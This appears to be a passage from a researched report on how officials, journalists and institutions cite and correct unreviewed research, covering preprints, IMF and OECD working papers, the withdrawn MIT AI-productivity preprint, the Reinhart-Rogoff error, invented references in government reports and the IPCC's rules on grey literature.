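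Most research on how journalists describe unreviewed work is about preprints in the COVID-19 pandemic. Van Schalkwyk and Dudek (2022), in *Reporting preprints in the media during the COVID-19 pandemic*, examined coverage on four South African news sites from the first half of 2020. They found 80 articles by local writers that mentioned preprints, and classified how the articles described 114 of the preprints.

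| How the article described the preprint | Share (percent) |
|---|---|
| No sign that the findings were provisional | 59 |
| "Preprint" or "not peer reviewed", without explanation | 24 |
| Some suggestion, such as "preliminary findings" | 11 |
| A clear statement that the findings were provisional | 5 |
| Misunderstood what a preprint or preprint server is | 2 |

In earlier studies, the share with no sign was about 27 percent in Brazil and 42.5 percent in English-language outlets, so practice varies a lot. The South African sample was small and excluded stories from international news agencies. The journalists often quoted other scientists, which can also warn readers.

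Journalists have since used fewer preprints, perhaps because they have become more cautious about them. Alperin, Shores and colleagues (2024), in *Stark Decline in Journalists' Use of Preprints Post-pandemic*, counted mentions of research in 92 English-language outlets from 2014 to 2023. By the end of 2023, preprints made up 2.1 percent of the research mentioned, compared with the 3.5 percent predicted by the pre-pandemic trend. Alperin and colleagues think journalists learned about the risks, but they did not examine how stories described the preprints. Mentions of journal articles also fell, to 35 percent below trend.

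The number of economics and social science papers mentioned from NBER and SSRN, two large collections, was about 90 percent below trend, but mentions of arXiv preprints did not fall. AI researchers post their work on arXiv, so whatever made journalists more cautious about preprints does not seem to have affected AI.

A label may not help much even when journalists include it. Fleerackers, Ratcliff and colleagues (2024), in *Public understanding of preprints*, asked about 1,700 Americans what "preprint" means after they had read a news story about one. Only about 10 percent of the general public and 28 percent of students answered accurately. A definition in the story helped the students but not the general public. In earlier experiments the paper describes, people found preprints as credible as peer-reviewed papers, even after reading a brief statement that the preprints had not been peer-reviewed.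 Only a longer explanation of peer review made them more sceptical.

Officials probably know more about research than the average newspaper reader, and none of these studies looked at IMF or OECD working papers. The mistake may be worse with institutional papers, though, because journalists who leave out "working paper" often attribute the work to "the IMF", whereas a preprint without its label is usually just called "a study".

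### How citation alone can create authority

Researchers also lose caveats when they cite one another. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) examines the claim that patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce beta amyloid in their muscle fibres, and that this protein, which is associated with Alzheimer's disease, damages the fibres. Greenberg, a neurologist, found 242 papers that discussed the claim and traced the 675 citations they made when discussing it.

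Ten of the papers reported the most important data. Four of them, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and six weakened or refuted it. The four supportive papers received 94 percent of the citations to these ten. Nobody published a rebuttal of the other six, and most authors ignored them.

Review articles spread the claim without testing it. Greenberg measured this by counting citation paths. If paper A cites B, and B cites C, there are three paths: A to B, B to C, and A to C through B, so paths multiply much faster than citations. The network had 636 supportive citations but 220,553 supportive paths, and four review articles by one research group lay on 95 percent of all the paths. An author who followed a few references would have found many papers that agreed and might not have noticed that they all led back to the same laboratory.

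Some citations also changed the original wording. One paper had proposed that the protein deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it for the claim that the deposits come before other damage, although no new experiment had shown this. Seven papers cited abstracts as if they were full papers, which let claims into the literature without peer review of the methods and data. Greenberg found the same distortions in grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, where researchers sometimes used them to justify funding requests.

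Greenberg chose a single claim in a small specialty, so the study can't show how often this happens. In this case, the main cause was selective citation. When Greenberg simulated a network in which authors also acknowledged the critical evidence, five of the six neglected papers became authorities. The 47 percent estimate is only partly similar. Many later studies reused the Oxford scores without testing them, as the review articles did with the myositis claim, but the OECD working papers became well known, so anyone researching the subject could easily find the disagreement.

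Puy, Linga and colleagues (2025), in *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support*, applied the same method to two claims that many policy documents repeat, that irrigation produces 40 percent of the world's crops and that it takes 70 percent of the fresh water people withdraw. They found 3,693 documents that made one of these claims or were cited for it. Only about 1.5 percent of the documents cited as support contained original data, and between 60 and 80 percent of the citation paths ended in a document that had no supporting data or did not contain the number. Using the available data, they calculated that the true shares could be anywhere from 18 to 50 percent of crops and from 45 to 90 percent of water.

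The most cited source for both irrigation numbers was a database run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. For irrigated grain, it covered only 47 countries and contained almost no measured data. Puy and colleagues suspect that people cited the database because of the organization's influence rather than its data. The AI estimates are better documented, since anyone can trace the 40 percent or the 1.5 points back to a calculation. But a figure can spread widely when authors trust an institution's name enough not to check, as happened with the irrigation numbers.

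### Latour's account of how claims become facts

The French sociologist Bruno Latour offered a general explanation in *Science in Action* (1987), which built on fieldwork in a California laboratory. He called the words that qualify a statement modalities. Some modalities lead readers back to how somebody produced the claim. If a sentence begins by naming the person who announced a hormone's structure, the laboratory and the method, readers may start to wonder whether the result is right. Other modalities lead readers on to what follows from the claim. If a writer mentions that the hormone's structure now makes a clinical trial possible, readers think about the trial and take the structure for granted.

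In Latour's view, a claim becomes a fact when later authors build on it without qualifying it. Eventually they stop citing a source at all, just as chemists do not cite one for the composition of water. The original author cannot control this process. Losing qualifications is therefore a normal part of how knowledge grows, and it is not necessarily a mistake if people have tested the claim along the way.

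The World Bank's use of the Oxford scores fits this account well. Once the scores were used in calculations about Ethiopia or India, readers focused on those countries and no longer saw that the scores relied on a workshop's labels for 70 American occupations. Georgieva's figure of half a percentage point of extra growth is an even clearer case, because it had no link to a source.

Latour's account fits less well here. He expected the source to fade as a claim became accepted, but officials who quote the 40 percent figure nearly always name the IMF, so by his standard the estimate has not become a fact. They leave out the eight authors, which suggests that they expect someone to question the number and want a well-known name behind it.

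The timing is also a problem for Latour's account. He describes wording that changes over the years as other researchers use a claim, but the IMF changed the verb in its own blog post on the day it published the note, before anyone had built on it.

Caveats can also come back. Georgieva returned to "exposed" in October 2026 after using looser wording in earlier speeches. In the irrigation study, authors had turned a cautious claim into a firm one in 9 percent of citation paths and done the reverse in about 8 percent. Careless copying seems to explain these changes at least as well as a steady drift towards certainty.

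### What the disclaimer is for

A disclaimer can protect the institution, leave its staff free to disagree, or inform readers, but the wording best suits the first purpose. For example, the notice on the IMF's background papers about a single country distanced both the Executive Board and that country's government from the contents. Governments own the IMF, and one might object strongly if a paper criticised its country's banks or taxes in the IMF's name.

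The notice also gives staff some freedom. Replying to the 2011 evaluation in the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Staff Response*, IMF staff argued that departments should not force economists to collaborate on papers, such as Staff Discussion Notes, that "represent the views of the individual authors". They also found it troubling that researchers might feel they had to "toe a line". If every working paper committed the IMF to its conclusions, managers would have to check each one against policy, and economists could publish fewer unwelcome findings. The survey results show that the notice did not remove the pressure on researchers, though it probably reduced it.

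The disclaimer is least useful to readers, who cannot tell from it who reviewed the paper or whether anyone outside the institution read it. An official deciding how far to trust an estimate most needs to know this. Few readers would guess that "authorized for distribution", on the title page of an IMF working paper, means less than "approved". A more useful notice might read: "One manager approved the release of this paper. No outside expert has reviewed it."

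Institutions have little reason to write disclaimers that carry over into citations. A disclaimer protects them even if nobody reads it, because they can point to it later.

### Harmless shorthand or borrowed authority?

One could argue that "the IMF estimates" is harmless shorthand. The IMF pays the economists and releases their papers under its name, and its managing director quotes them. Journalists can hardly be expected to separate the economists' views from the IMF's when the IMF itself does not. Experienced officials know roughly what the phrase means, and those in advanced economies who told the evaluators that they checked other sources were not misled.

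The institution, for its part, gains authority without taking responsibility. When a paper attracts attention, the institution's leaders quote its number, and if the number proves wrong, the disclaimer attributes it to the authors. The 2011 evaluation by the IMF Independent Evaluation Office has some evidence of how much the name matters. Articles that IMF economists published in outside journals were among their best research because referees had reviewed them. But the evaluation found that the IMF got little recognition for most of them, since most officials did not follow the journals and those who did often overlooked the authors' affiliations. Working papers had weaker review, but readers took them for the IMF's views.

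Readers still hold the institution partly responsible. The evaluators warned that weak papers damage the reputation of all IMF research. The commentator who knew that the jobs note was not the IMF's formal view still ended by asking what interest the IMF had in it, and took Georgieva's byline as a sign that the IMF had one.

Attributing a working paper's findings to the institution that published it can do harm if the institution hasn't adopted them. The IMF's managing director has quoted the 40 percent figure for nearly three years, so it is now in practice the IMF's figure, and the IMF should answer for it. Imam and Temple's estimate of 65 years is still only their own, because the IMF has not adopted it in the same way.

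The shorthand also causes confusion when an institution's economists publish different numbers. An official who attributes both of the IMF staff's ranges for AI's effect on Britain to "the IMF" will probably conclude that the IMF has cut its forecast.

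## What happens when a cited paper turns out to be wrong?

An official who copies a figure from a press release will probably not learn if the underlying paper later proves wrong. An author may invent the data or make an honest mistake, or a sound estimate may go out of date. *The transformative power of AI* (Lagarde, 2025), a speech by the ECB's president in Frankfurt on 1 April 2025, probably contains an example of each. One of its footnotes cites a paper that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) disowned six weeks later.

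### The MIT preprint

In late 2024 economists had several experiments on AI in office work but very little on AI in scientific research. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) seemed to fill the gap. The preprint described a large American company that had given an AI tool for designing new materials to 1,018 scientists, in random order. It reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials than those without it, that patent filings rose by 39 percent, and that product innovation rose by 17 percent. It also reported that the best researchers almost doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, and that 82 percent of the scientists surveyed said they enjoyed their work less.

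Aidan Toner-Rodgers was a second-year PhD student at MIT, where two of the best-known economists in the field supported his work. Acemoglu, who had just shared the Nobel prize, called it "fantastic", and David Autor said "I was floored", according to *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a materials scientist's post on The BS Detector. The result didn't fit either man's view. Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that Autor hopes AI will let less-trained people do expert work, and that Acemoglu doubts it will raise productivity much. *Nature* and *The Atlantic* covered the paper.

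| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | A witness cites the paper in testimony to the US Congress |
| 29 December 2024 | The *Wall Street Journal* features the paper, with praise from Acemoglu and Autor |
| 5 January 2025 | Charles Elkan, a computer scientist in San Diego, emails both economists with doubts |
| 31 January 2025 | Corning, a materials company, complains about a web domain that resembles its own |
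| February 2025 | MIT's disciplinary committee takes up the case |
| 27 March 2025 | The Congressional Research Service summarises the paper for Congress |
| 1 April 2025 | Lagarde cites it |
| 16 May 2025 | MIT states that it has no confidence in the paper |
| 20 May 2025 | arXiv marks it as withdrawn |

Elkan thought the tool sounded too good for 2022, when it supposedly dated from. He knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, 3M and Corning, and couldn't see why either would keep such a success secret. The World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency that handled Corning's complaint, found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered the domain.

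In May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the "provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the findings. MIT had told Toner-Rodgers to withdraw the preprint, but he had not, so the university asked arXiv to do it.

MIT did not publish the results of its inquiry, citing student privacy law. In messages to other students, Toner-Rodgers admitted faking an agreement to use the data but maintained that the data were real. Corning and 3M told Dugan and Lahart that they had run no such experiment and given Toner-Rodgers no data. The reporters also compared two drafts of the paper and found that the scientists worked in 421 teams in the April 2024 draft and 221 in the September draft.

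Both official citations came in the four months between Elkan's email and MIT's statement, when almost nobody outside the inquiry knew there was a problem. Five days after the email, *Will AI help or hurt workers?* (Daniel, 2025), a notice on an MIT website, reported that both economists had "raved" about the research. Toner-Rodgers presented it at a workshop in March. MIT had reasons to keep quiet, since an accusation can be false and publicity can ruin a student. A journal in the same position can publish an "expression of concern", which warns readers that an inquiry is under way without prejudging it. Preprint servers and working-paper series rarely have anything similar.

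Peer review might not have caught the problem. Toner-Rodgers had submitted the paper to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, a leading economics journal, and claimed on his website that the editors had invited a revision. The BS Detector's writer thought the least plausible parts were in the materials science, which an economist would be unlikely to question. For example, the paper measured how new each material was by comparing crystal structures across metals, polymers and other very different substances, which is hard even for specialists.

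Any careful economist could have seen other signs. One table marked an estimate of 0.195, with a standard error of 0.105, as significant at the 1 percent level. The estimate is only 1.86 times its standard error, which is normally too low for significance even at the 5 percent level.

### What happened to the documents that cited it

The Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025) summarised three studies for members of Congress. The March version reported the 44 percent as fact and did not mention that the paper was an unreviewed preprint. The other two studies found that AI helped less experienced workers most, and this one found the opposite, so the analyst concluded that a lot was still unknown.

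The Congressional Research Service removed the case study in an update dated 16 May, the day of MIT's statement. A note at the end named the paper and quoted and linked to MIT's warning. Few institutions correct themselves this quickly or openly. But the update still concluded that the findings "highlight how much is still unknown", although the two remaining studies largely agreed with each other. The note also linked to the full paper on Toner-Rodgers's website, where readers would not see arXiv's withdrawal notice.

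The ECB did not correct its version of the speech. The footnote was still there in July 2026, with no warning, on the ECB's website. Lagarde had cited the paper as one of three newer studies in which high performers gained most from AI, and had concluded that inequality between workers was likely to rise. The BIS also republished the speech, with a link to the student's website.

In January 2026, RePEc also still showed the full abstract of Toner-Rodgers's paper without a withdrawal notice. The entry called it "revised May 2025", probably because the catalogue's software recorded the withdrawal as a new version. The entry also listed a German working paper on AI and jobs among the works citing the paper. MIT's notice that the economists had "raved" was still online, unchanged.

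By contrast, the technology blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who had written about the paper in February 2025, added a dated note about MIT's statement above his original post and left the old text in place (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Readers could see both what he had believed and why he no longer did. Stanford's web page *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists the ECB speech and the congressional document under the case. Someone had to compile that list by hand because no system links a withdrawn preprint to the speeches that mention it.

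### Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet

The best-known error in an economics paper that governments relied on is in "Growth in a Time of Debt", a working paper that Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, a former chief economist of the IMF, released in January 2010. The *American Economic Review* published it that May in an issue of conference papers, which did not go through the journal's usual refereeing. Reinhart and Rogoff grouped the years from 1946 to 2009 in 20 advanced economies by government debt as a share of GDP. They reported average growth of between 2.8 and 4.1 percent a year in the groups with debt below 90 percent of GDP, and −0.1 percent in the group above that level.

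Politicians who wanted to cut deficits began citing the study's threshold. George Osborne used it in a lecture in February 2010, three months before becoming Britain's finance minister. In the United States, the 2012 budget plan from Paul Ryan, who chaired the House budget committee, called the study "conclusive empirical evidence". In February 2013 Olli Rehn, the European commissioner for economic affairs, wrote to finance ministers that it was widely acknowledged that debt above 90 percent of GDP tended to go with years of low growth.

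Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the result for a class and could not. Reinhart sent him the original spreadsheet. In April 2013 he and two of his professors, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin, published his findings, also as a working paper.

Herndon, Ash and Pollin found three problems in Reinhart and Rogoff's "Growth in a Time of Debt." A formula that should have averaged all 20 countries stopped five rows early, leaving out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Data were missing for Australia, Canada and New Zealand in the first years after the Second World War, when those countries had high debt and mostly grew fast. Reinhart and Rogoff also gave each country the same weight, no matter how many years its debt had been above 90 percent of GDP.

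The average included only one high-debt year for New Zealand, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6 percent. That year had as much weight as Britain's 19 high-debt years, when growth averaged 2.4 percent. With the four missing years restored, New Zealand's average rises to 2.6 percent. The two middle rows of this table are calculated from the country averages in the critique.

| Calculation | Average growth with debt above 90 percent of GDP (percent a year) |
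|---|---|
| As published, with seven countries | −0.1 |
| Formula corrected, which adds Belgium | 0.3 |
| Missing years added for Australia, Canada and New Zealand | 1.9 |
| Each year weighted equally instead of each country | 2.2 |

News stories made the spreadsheet error famous, but correcting the formula changes the result by less than half a percentage point. Most of the difference comes from the missing years. In the corrected figures, growth is 3.2 percent in the group just below the 90 percent threshold and 2.2 percent above it. High debt still goes with slower growth, but growth does not collapse at 90 percent.

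Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error at once and posted an erratum in May 2013. They denied picking their data to get a result, saying they had not yet checked the early figures when they wrote the paper. They defended weighting countries equally, arguing that otherwise a few countries with long spells of high debt would dominate. They also noted that their median for the top group had been 1.6 percent, much closer to the critics' figure than their average was, and that their longer 2012 study had found a gap of 1.2 points.

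The journal did not retract the article, and its editors would have had no clear reason to, since only the formula was plainly a mistake. Economists can reasonably disagree about how to weight countries, and neither side's figures show whether debt slows growth or slow growth increases debt. In 2014 three IMF economists, Andrea Pescatori, Damiano Sandri and John Simon, found no particular threshold above which debt sharply damaged medium-term growth. Their study was itself a working paper, so anyone who wanted to cite an IMF view could now cite a finding against the 90 percent threshold.

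Neither Britain nor the European Commission announced a change in policy in response to the correction. Both had other reasons for cutting deficits, such as fear of losing bond investors' confidence, and the paper had probably done more to support their decisions than to cause them.

### How journals and institutions correct papers

When journal editors conclude that an article is unsound, they normally publish a retraction notice, leave the article online with a prominent mark, and register the notice with Crossref, which links it to the article. If the article is still usable, they publish a correction instead. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2025) reported more than 59,000 retractions in its database, which is now part of Crossref. Some reference-management software checks this database and warns researchers when they are about to cite a retracted paper.

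The system still misses a lot. The Conversation's *Problematic Paper Screener*, an article by researchers who build software to find suspect papers, reports that more than 764,000 articles cite retracted work. Some came out before the retraction or cite the work to criticise it, so fewer have a real problem.

Institutions do not have a shared procedure like this one. The notices on their working papers do not explain what will happen if a paper proves wrong. What happens in practice depends on the institution:

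- The OECD's publications refer readers to a web page of corrigenda, which lists corrections by title. Readers have to think of looking there.
- The IMF has rules for correcting reports that have gone to its Executive Board. They limit changes to matters such as factual mistakes and unclear wording, mainly to stop governments from softening criticism. Working papers do not go to the Board.
- The Bank of England often replaces a staff working paper with a revised version and gives the date of the original, which shows that something has changed but not always what.

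Often an institution publishes a later paper with a different number. The OECD's 9 and 14 percent estimates of jobs at risk corrected Frey and Osborne's 47 percent this way. Economists prefer this because it treats disagreement as normal, but it works only for readers who see both papers. The least useful correction is a number that changes without explanation, as when Georgieva's figure for exposed jobs in low-income countries went from 26 to 23 percent.

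The IMF and the OECD already register their papers with Crossref, so with little extra work they could attach correction notices to them, as journals do. The notices would reach researchers' software, but not speeches and briefings, which are seldom registered. The staff who publish a speech would still have to check its footnotes from time to time, or at least add a note when somebody reports a problem.

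### False references in official reports

Some official reports cite papers that never existed, so nobody can correct the source. Language models can invent references with real researchers' names and plausible titles, and several governments published such references in 2025.

In May 2025 the White House released a report on children's health by its Make America Healthy Again commission. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the cited studies did not exist. Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist credited with one of them, said she had not written it. The White House blamed formatting problems and replaced the file.

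Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's employment department about the computer system that penalises people on welfare. Christopher Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist and an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October 2025 the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model, and Deloitte returned part of its fee. The department maintained that the recommendations had not changed, which, if true, suggests that they did not depend on the false references.

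An education plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, released in August 2025, had at least 15 apparently false references, according to the broadcaster CBC. One was to a film that does not exist, and the same reference appears in a university style guide as a made-up example.

In each case an outsider found the problem after publication. Yet a false reference is the easiest fault to find, because a junior official or a simple program can look up every title in a few hours. The check is worth doing even when the report's conclusions seem sound, since a reader who finds one invented source has reason to doubt the others. It cannot replace reading the sources, because it would not have caught Toner-Rodgers's paper, which exists but apparently used fabricated data.

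### Why fraud, error and age need different remedies

If a paper's data are invented, none of its findings can be kept or corrected. An institution that cited the paper has to remove the claim, explain why, and check which of its own conclusions relied on it. Re-running the author's code, as the World Bank does for some of its papers, would not detect the fraud, because invented data can still reproduce the published results. Someone has to confirm with the source that the data exist. After the scandal, MIT's economists discussed examining students' raw data more closely, according to Dugan and Lahart, and Acemoglu predicted that people in economics would become "more paranoid".

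An honest error should be followed by a corrected figure and an account of what changed. Lagarde's speech probably has a small error in a footnote, which cites the wrong paper for the claim that AI mostly benefits the best investors. The cited paper is about using AI to find corporate risks in transcripts of companies' calls with investors. Its three authors also helped write a paper on AI and inequality among investors, which fits the claim much better. Errors are easier to find when authors share their files. Herndon needed Reinhart's spreadsheet to identify the faulty formula, and he published his findings more than three years after the original paper came out.

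The MIT paper has been withdrawn and the investor footnote points to the wrong study, so only one of Lagarde's three references still supports the sentence as given. That reference is an experiment with small business owners in Kenya, in which an AI adviser helped the stronger ones and left the weaker ones worse off. The claim may still be right, but it rests on much less evidence than the footnotes suggest.

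An outdated estimate needs a date and a link to the newer one. Retracting it would wrongly imply that the authors had made a mistake. A few weeks after Lagarde gave a speech quoting the ILO's 2023 figures on jobs that generative AI could automate, the ILO published its revised index in May 2025. The speech was accurate at the time, so the ECB doesn't need to change it, but anyone who quotes it now should use the newer figures. The ILO made this easier than most institutions do by presenting the second paper as a refinement of the first.

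It can be hard to tell whether a newer estimate has replaced an older one. Lagarde said that AI could add about 0.3 percentage points a year to the euro area's TFP growth, or roughly 3 percent over ten years. In March 2026 Lane spoke of more than 4 percentage points over the next decade, according to Reuters' *AI may boost euro area productivity growth by 4% in 10 years* (2026). The estimate has gone up if Lane meant TFP, but it may have gone down if he meant output per worker, because Acemoglu's multiplier converts a 3 percent gain in TFP into a gain of about 5 percent in output per worker. A sentence in the later speech comparing the two figures would have made this clear.

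## What rules have been tried for using unreviewed sources?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rewrote its rules on unreviewed sources after a wrong date got into one of its reports. The IPCC is a United Nations body in which scientists assess climate research for nearly 200 governments. Much of the information it needs about costs and policies never appears in journals. The same is true of information about AI and jobs, but the IPCC has been dealing with the problem for much longer.

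### The glaciers that would be gone by 2035

In 2007 an IPCC working group reported that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 "and perhaps sooner" if the Earth kept warming at its current rate. It cited a 2005 report by the conservation charity WWF. *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation* (Cogley et al., 2010), a letter to the journal *Science*, traced WWF's claim to a 1999 news story in *New Scientist* about an unpublished study. That study gave no date for the glaciers' disappearance.

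The IPCC also wrote that the Himalayan glaciers would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035, although they cover only about 33,000. Cogley and colleagues thought someone had miscopied a 1996 document, which gave those areas for all the world's glaciers and the year as 2350. To vanish by 2035, the Himalayan glaciers would have had to lose ice 25 times as fast as they did between 1960 and 1999. By the time the letter came out, the IPCC's chairman had repeated the 2035 date.

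Six experts read the passage in the first draft without objecting. On the second draft, one reviewer pointed out that the passage had the glaciers disappearing in one sentence and only shrinking in the next. Another, Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University, listed studies suggesting that some glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing. An author noted being "unable to get hold of the suggested references", and the text did not change. But when India's government asked for a reference or a deletion in the draft summary for policymakers, the authors removed the passage, so the date never reached the summary that governments approve.

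The IPCC already required authors to review the quality and validity of each source before using it, which should have prevented this. In January 2010, it admitted that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence (IPCC, 2010).

### What the 2010 review recommended

The UN secretary-general and the IPCC's chairman asked the InterAcademy Council, an association of the world's science academies, to review how the IPCC worked, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–13 May 2011* (2011). The economist Harold Shapiro chaired the committee, which had four months to do the review.

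Some people who wrote to the committee wanted the IPCC to use only peer-reviewed literature. The committee disagreed because this would have excluded reports from the World Bank, the International Energy Agency and farmers' cooperatives. It cited a count of the 14,000 references in the IPCC's 2001 assessment. Journal articles made up 84 percent of those in the volume on physical science, but only 36 percent in the volume on cutting emissions, which relies heavily on economics.

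The committee thought the existing rule was adequate but found that authors did not always follow it. Unreviewed sources were supposed to carry a note in the reference list, but a search of the 2007 reports found few such notes. The committee recommended better guidance on judging these sources, a list of unacceptable types, stronger enforcement and proper flagging. Shapiro told reporters that grey literature "often is relevant and appropriate for inclusion", Scientific American reported.

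### The procedure, step by step

Governments agreed to the recommendation in October 2010, and the following May the IPCC (2011) replaced its old rule with a new one covering all literature. It works like this:

1. Authors give priority to peer-reviewed literature where it exists.
2. They exclude some types of source. Blogs, social media, broadcasts and personal communications are unacceptable, and newspapers and magazines are generally not valid.
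3. The chapter's authors judge the quality and validity of every remaining source before using it.
4. If a source is not publicly available, the authors send a copy to the IPCC's support staff, and reviewers can ask to see it.
5. Review editors, of whom each chapter has two to four, help the authors apply the rules consistently.
6. The authors list all their sources together, reviewed or not.
7. After publication, the IPCC's secretariat keeps copies of the sources that the public cannot get, in case someone reports an error.

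For the third step, authors have eight questions from the IPCC's *Notes on the Informal Task Group on Procedures* (2010). They cover who issued the document, what it adds, whether a journal article has the same information, and whether other evidence supports or contradicts it. They also cover its authors' qualifications, who reviewed it, why the authors wrote it and who paid. The last question is why nobody published the information in a peer-reviewed journal. Checking for contrary evidence would have led the glacier authors to the studies that Fowler listed.

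Under the same guidance, authors can cite a paper in the first two drafts if it has been submitted to a journal, but in the final draft only if the journal has accepted it. Otherwise they have to remove the reference, along with any statement that has no other support.

The ban on magazines would not have stopped the 2035 date, because the IPCC report cited WWF rather than *New Scientist*, and reports from charities are still allowed. To discover the problem, someone would have had to check where WWF found the date.

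The new rule also leaves out the flagging of grey literature that the committee had asked for. Delegates discussed how hard it was to separate reviewed from grey literature, with World Bank and International Energy Agency reports among the difficult cases. They then agreed not to flag grey literature in IPCC reports and to concentrate on the quality of every source, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported. The IPCC (2011) nevertheless announced in a press release that governments had implemented the recommendations on grey literature.

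The delegates had a point, since a flag would have grouped a World Bank flagship report with pamphlets. But they could have asked authors to record who had reviewed each source, as the IPCC does well for its own documents. Under procedures that the IPCC (2011) adopted that November, governments "approve" a summary line by line but only "accept" a full report, whose cover must state that they have not approved it in detail. Its workshop papers must carry a notice that the material "has not been subject to formal IPCC review processes". Readers learn much more from these labels than from the disclaimer on an IMF working paper.

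The IPCC also has a written procedure for errors, which most publishers of working papers lack. Under the IPCC (2018) protocol, anyone can report an error to the secretariat. The current leaders of the working group decide whether to act, and they must consult the chapter's authors before a correction goes online. If the authors deny the error, outside experts review it, usually within two months. If there is still no agreement, the IPCC posts a "contested erratum". The protocol covers only mistakes that authors could have avoided at the time, so it cannot be used to update old findings.

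There is little evidence on how well the IPCC's rules on unreviewed literature have worked. The IPCC defended them in a 2012 statement. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable development institute, it said that it had always considered the "appropriate use" of such literature important and that its authors had extra responsibility when they used it. The statement doesn't show whether authors followed the rules. To find out, someone would have to go through the reference lists and check how the authors judged their sources.

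The preference for journals also has a drawback. IIED (2026), a research institute in London, interviewed nine authors from the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, all of whom had worked with Indigenous knowledge. It concluded that the IPCC's reliance on peer-reviewed literature creates tension with such knowledge. For a similar reason, AI assessments could miss what workers and unions know about how employers use AI.

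The IPCC is supposed to review its principles and procedures every five years. The IPCC (2026) said it withdrew the review from a session's agenda during the pandemic so that members could discuss it in person. This March it postponed the review to future sessions, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *IPCC wraps up 64th plenary session in Bangkok* (2026). The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2026) reported that disputes over the timetable for the next assessment had spread to the discussion of the procedures.

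### What AI assessments require

The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has the most explicit standard among the AI assessments. Its first two full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. According to a footnote in Bommasani (2025), *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, the report does not require peer review, and its writers choose sources they consider high quality, looking at originality, impact, and openness about methods, limitations and opposing views.

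Both editions put an asterisk beside a reference if an AI company published it, or if it is a preprint and at least half of its authors work for such companies. The asterisk marks a possible conflict of interest, not a lack of review. A preprint by university researchers has no asterisk, so readers have to check the reference to see that it is a preprint. An IMF discussion note or the MIT preprint with the apparently invented data would not get one either.

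The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. The panel must produce a yearly summary of existing research that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a phrase taken almost word for word from the IPCC. The resolution calls for "evidence-based scientific assessments" but does not specify which sources the panel may use or whether it must mark preprints and company reports. Bommasani wrote in 2025 that the panel's exact function was unclear and that President Trump's remarks at the UN that September might have jeopardized its role.

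Governor Gavin Newsom requested the third assessment, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advised lawmakers to "rigorously leverage a broad spectrum of evidence", including simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons. They explained that medicine can put randomised trials first because its science is mature, while researchers do not yet have rigorous ways to evaluate AI. They cite sources only by number in the text, so a reader has to look up each one to tell a preprint from a journal article.

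In other respects, the California report received more scrutiny than most working papers. It lists 24 people who reviewed the March 2025 draft, and summarises the feedback and the changes made in response. It also includes the familiar disclaimer that the work does not represent the positions of the authors' institutions.

| Assessment | Rule on unreviewed sources | Does it mark them? |
|---|---|---|
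| IPCC, before 2011 | Authors could use them after assessing their quality | Required, but authors seldom did it |
| IPCC, since 2011 | Same assessment for all sources, with some types excluded | No |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Expert authors judge quality | Only work from AI companies |
| UN scientific panel | The founding resolution has none | The founding resolution does not require it |
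| California report | Broad range of evidence | Not in the text |

### How much evidence governments should wait for

The main dispute over evidence in AI policy is how much governments need before they act. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, partly because he thought it lacked an empirical basis. He asked for the California report around the same time.

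People who want higher standards argue that AI rules are expensive and hard to repeal, and may protect nobody if lawmakers have misjudged the risk. In a 2024 essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction should not guide policy, because forecasters have neither comparable past events nor a tested theory to calculate them from. The 47 percent estimate, which rested on opinions gathered at a workshop, supports their caution.

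In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argued against requiring strong evidence before regulating AI. They pointed out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. They also argued that the available evidence is skewed, because new kinds of harm leave no record until they happen and AI companies decide which of their internal findings to publish. If a government acts only on reviewed studies, a company has a reason to keep unfavourable data to itself.

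The historical comparison is the weaker part of their case. By the mid-1960s scientists already had strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, and the tobacco companies were disputing it. For many AI risks, though, the evidence is thin, and it is hard to tell in advance which warnings will prove right.

The argument about data is stronger, and it applies to jobs as well as safety. The Stanford study of young workers needed payroll records from ADP and an AI company's data on how people used its chatbot, and neither firm was required to share its data. Bommasani pointed out that researchers submitted over 25,000 papers to a single AI conference in 2025, yet there was still very little evidence on what people use AI models for.

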